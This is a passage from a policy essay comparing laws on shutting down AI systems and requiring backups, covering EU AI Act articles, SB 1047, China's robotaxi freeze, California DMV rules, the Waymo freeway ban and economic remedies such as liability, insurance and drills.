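Other states have mostly copied the weaker wording. The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from ALEC, an association of conservative legislators, repeats Montana's phrase about developing a risk management policy. So does New Hampshire's HB 1124, according to New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). In both bills, the phrase describes an interest that could justify a restriction, so they allow a rule about such policies but don't create one.

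Ohio's HB 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, would require the policies. As introduced, the bill also listed the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure as a compelling interest, which would have provided a firm legal basis for a future duty to keep that infrastructure running. A House committee later approved an amended version.

*Right to Compute Explained*, an overview by the advocates Barkley and Chinault from the 2026 legislative season, lists Montana's right-to-compute law as the only one enacted, with bills pending in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire. Barkley and Chinault also write that states can require "human override mechanisms" for critical infrastructure without undermining the right to compute. By that standard, Montana could have kept at least its duty to stop.

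### Stopping and redundancy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. That wording suits machines that are safe once stopped, such as a welding robot, better than machines that people need to keep running, such as a ventilator.

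Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one option among several. The redundancy applies to the AI system itself, so a second computer running the same software, like the one at NATS, the UK air traffic control provider, could count.

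Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the AI must assign competent people to oversee the system and must suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. None of these articles requires a waterworks to own standby pumps. The closest European requirement is in the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law under which operators in sectors such as water, energy and health must plan for business continuity, including backups and disaster recovery.

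The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for AI in areas such as water supply, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Articles 14 and 15 would not bind the developer of a waterworks' AI until December 2027. Cars fall under separate vehicle approval rules, so the two articles do not apply directly to driverless taxis.

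### California's vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut a model down completely, and to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Montana's original bill used very similar wording but put the duty on the organisation using the AI.

A developer can consider the disruption a shutdown would cause without being able to prevent it. It may not know which customers run waterworks, and it cannot install pumps for them. A waterworks can install its own pumps, but it cannot delay a shutdown that the developer orders. Customers would be safest if the law required developers to give warning when possible and waterworks to keep a fallback.

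Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Barkley and Chinault similarly object that it would have regulated computing power instead of demonstrated harm. SB 53, California's 2025 law on large models, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to build a shutdown capability.

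### China's freeze on new permits

After the Wuhan failure, China called for a safety review and stopped issuing new driverless taxi licences in April 2026. The freeze kept companies from growing their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to more cities, as Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

By 23 July China was authorising driverless taxis again, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Momenta received a test licence in Shenzhen that month. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

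The freeze punished companies whose cars had not failed. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that Baidu's shares fell by 3.9% and its rivals' shares fell less. Such a freeze gives every company a reason to care about its rivals' backups and to support a common standard. But it also means that a company's own care protects it less, because a company with an excellent backup waits as long as one with none.

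China's mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems will take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It covers cars whether or not they need a driver ready to take over. Zhang Xiang, a visiting professor quoted by Chi (2026) in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, expects companies to compete over the completeness of their safety cases instead of test mileage.

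### California's new rules for stopped cars

The United States had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles when Gioino wrote in May 2026, and a House bill to create one was still a draft. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies with driverless cars and light vans have had to certify since 1 July that:

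- staff who know the car's situation answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds
- emergency workers beside a car can reach those staff just as quickly through a voice link
- remote staff can immobilise the car, move it as an emergency worker directs, or let the emergency worker move it
- the company orders its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic message.

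Under the new limit, dispatchers would have waited at most 15.5 minutes in total across the 31 calls they made to Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. The rules also settle a dispute from the March hearing, where Waymo would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its cars' software.

The phone line should be cheap to provide. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about six an hour, so if each took five minutes, two or three people could probably answer nearly all of them in time. But the certification does not require these people to be separate from the remote assistance staff who help the cars. If the company moves remote assistance staff to the phones in an emergency, more cars will wait at dark junctions.

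None of these certifications sets a deadline for getting a stopped car off the road. The company has two minutes to order its cars to leave, but the limit doesn't cover how long they take to do so, and a car waiting for permission to cross a junction may be unable to obey. Companies must describe how they will deal with cars that reach a minimal risk condition and what takes over if the communication link fails. They also need a redundant communications network for monitoring their cars. These provisions come close to a duty to continue, but they let the company set most of the standard.

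California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also says that companies must report immobilised vehicles. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but a record of violations may be enough to change its behaviour.

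The rules may not last in their current form. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the Teamsters union has promised legal action, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn the rules. The law firm also thinks federal vehicle law might override some design requirements, such as the voice link.

### The freeway ban on Waymo

The new rules let the DMV immediately restrict part of a company's service if it finds an "imminent hazard". On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, the DMV banned the company from the state's freeways. The DMV also cited a car that had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent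 hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban covers Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. On 20 November it recalled its cars to update how their software handles closed lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. The ban was still in force the next day, when Hogan described the recall in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo can get the ban lifted by submitting data that convinces the DMV it has fixed the problem.

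The DMV imposed the ban because of how the cars drove, not because they lacked a backup, but the ban still shows why a partial restriction is useful. If a regulator can only allow or forbid the whole service, it has to weigh a danger on freeways against the loss of every trip in the state. Banning only freeway trips disrupts far less service, so the regulator can justify acting on weaker evidence. Similarly, a supervisor with working standby pumps can stop an AI sooner when it behaves suspiciously.

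### The UN regulation

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 focuses on the vehicle and its manufacturer. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a safety case backed by tests, and a way to monitor cars in use. New UN vehicle regulations normally take effect about six months after adoption, so this one would take effect in early 2027.

Countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom, can then apply the regulation. The United States and China, the two countries where whole fleets have stopped, belong only to a parallel agreement. It lets each country decide whether to turn a matching text into national law, so these two may never do so. Even where the regulation applies, approving a car cannot show whether the company will have enough remote staff and tow trucks during a blackout.

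### Which remedies would make a company buy the backup?

Besides setting detailed requirements, governments can change how much a missing backup costs a company. The hypothetical company in the cost model, which would bear $100 million of a possible $500 million loss, buys a backup only if doing so saves it more than $2 million a year on average.

| Remedy | Company's yearly saving from the backup | Does it buy? |
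|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 million | No |
| Strict liability, company has $500 million | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, company has $100 million | $0.9 million | No |
| Full insurance, premium reflects the backup | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, same premium either way | Nothing | No |
| Emergency crews charge $1 million per failure | $0.9 million | No |
| Suspension that costs a rich company $180 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

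The suspension in the last row lasts four months, about as long as Baidu's in Wuhan, and costs the company $1.5 million a day. If the government instead requires the backup, the company has to buy it regardless of how much money the backup saves.

Laws that require backups solve the problem of competition, and they work even when a company could never afford to pay for the harm it causes. An American railway law shows how much such backups can cost. In September 2008, a train driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and the collision killed 25 people. Congress soon required railways to equip many lines with a system that stops a train if the driver does not. The railways finished installing it in 2020, five years after the original deadline. The federal regulator had estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth,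 so even HSE's strict test, with a disproportion factor of ten, would not have required it.

A mandate can also specify the wrong backup. In 2017 a hurricane cut power to the air conditioning at a Florida nursing home, and 12 residents died after days of heat. State rules had required emergency power, but not for cooling. Florida now requires nursing homes to keep residents cool for 96 hours without mains power. Naming the service and how long it must last is better than requiring "a generator", and it lets each home choose the cheapest way to comply.

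**Strict liability** makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent. This corrects the incentive to leave losses to outsiders and lets the company choose its own precautions. But companies can respond by keeping their assets out of claimants' reach. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that the wish to avoid liability for long-term hazards, such as toxic chemicals, increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and a patient whose ambulance arrived late would still have to prove that the delay caused the injury.

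**Compulsory insurance** is a remedy for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The best evidence on its effects comes from underground fuel tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied a US state that stopped paying for leak cleanups from a public fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. The frequency of costly leaks fell by more than 20% because insurers charged more for risky tanks. Those insurers had many years of data on leaks and could inspect the tanks. Insurers have far less data on blackouts that stop a whole fleet, and if they charge the same premium with or without a backup, insurance removes a company's remaining reason to buy one.

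California already requires driverless car companies to show that they can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. The legal minimum is $5 million, which is 1% of the loss in the example. The requirement covers injury and damage from collisions and accidents, so it may not cover harm to a patient whose ambulance is blocked. Higher limits would raise premiums, which could keep even careful small companies out of the market.

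**Charging companies for emergency crews** stops them from using a public service for free. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, told the March hearing that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", Gioino reported. No plausible bill for a fire crew's time would make the company in the example buy its backup, but a charge could lead a company to hire its own recovery drivers, because small obstructions happen often.

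Requiring companies to recover their own stalled driverless cars may be more effective than charging them when public crews do it. In 2000 Salt Lake City stopped sending police to most burglar alarms until a private guard had checked them, and police responses to alarms fell by about 90%. A city cannot fully apply this approach to driverless cars, because firefighters will not leave a stalled car in front of a burning building while they wait for its owner. It could require companies to station recovery staff nearby, but the companies would have to pay them even on quiet days.

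Making a company's permit depend on an annual drill guards against backups that exist only on paper. It also gives a manager who expects to leave in five years a reason to keep the backup, because the company could lose its permit at the next drill if the backup were cancelled.

American nuclear plants have to hold a full emergency exercise with local authorities every two years. This requirement shows that regulators can run such a system, but not how many injuries the exercises prevent, because there is no comparable group of plants without them. Relying on state and local governments can also give them a veto. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never entered commercial service, largely because the county and state refused to take part in its evacuation plan.

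A drill for driverless taxis could be much cheaper, because inspectors could send a company's remote staff thousands of simulated requests without stopping any cars. In the earlier example, 20 workers could keep only 200 of 800 cars moving when each car sent six requests an hour. The DMV can already limit fleet size, so it could cap that company at 200 cars during a blackout until the company passed the drill with more. Inspectors should run the drill unannounced, because a company that knew the date could bring in extra staff for the day.
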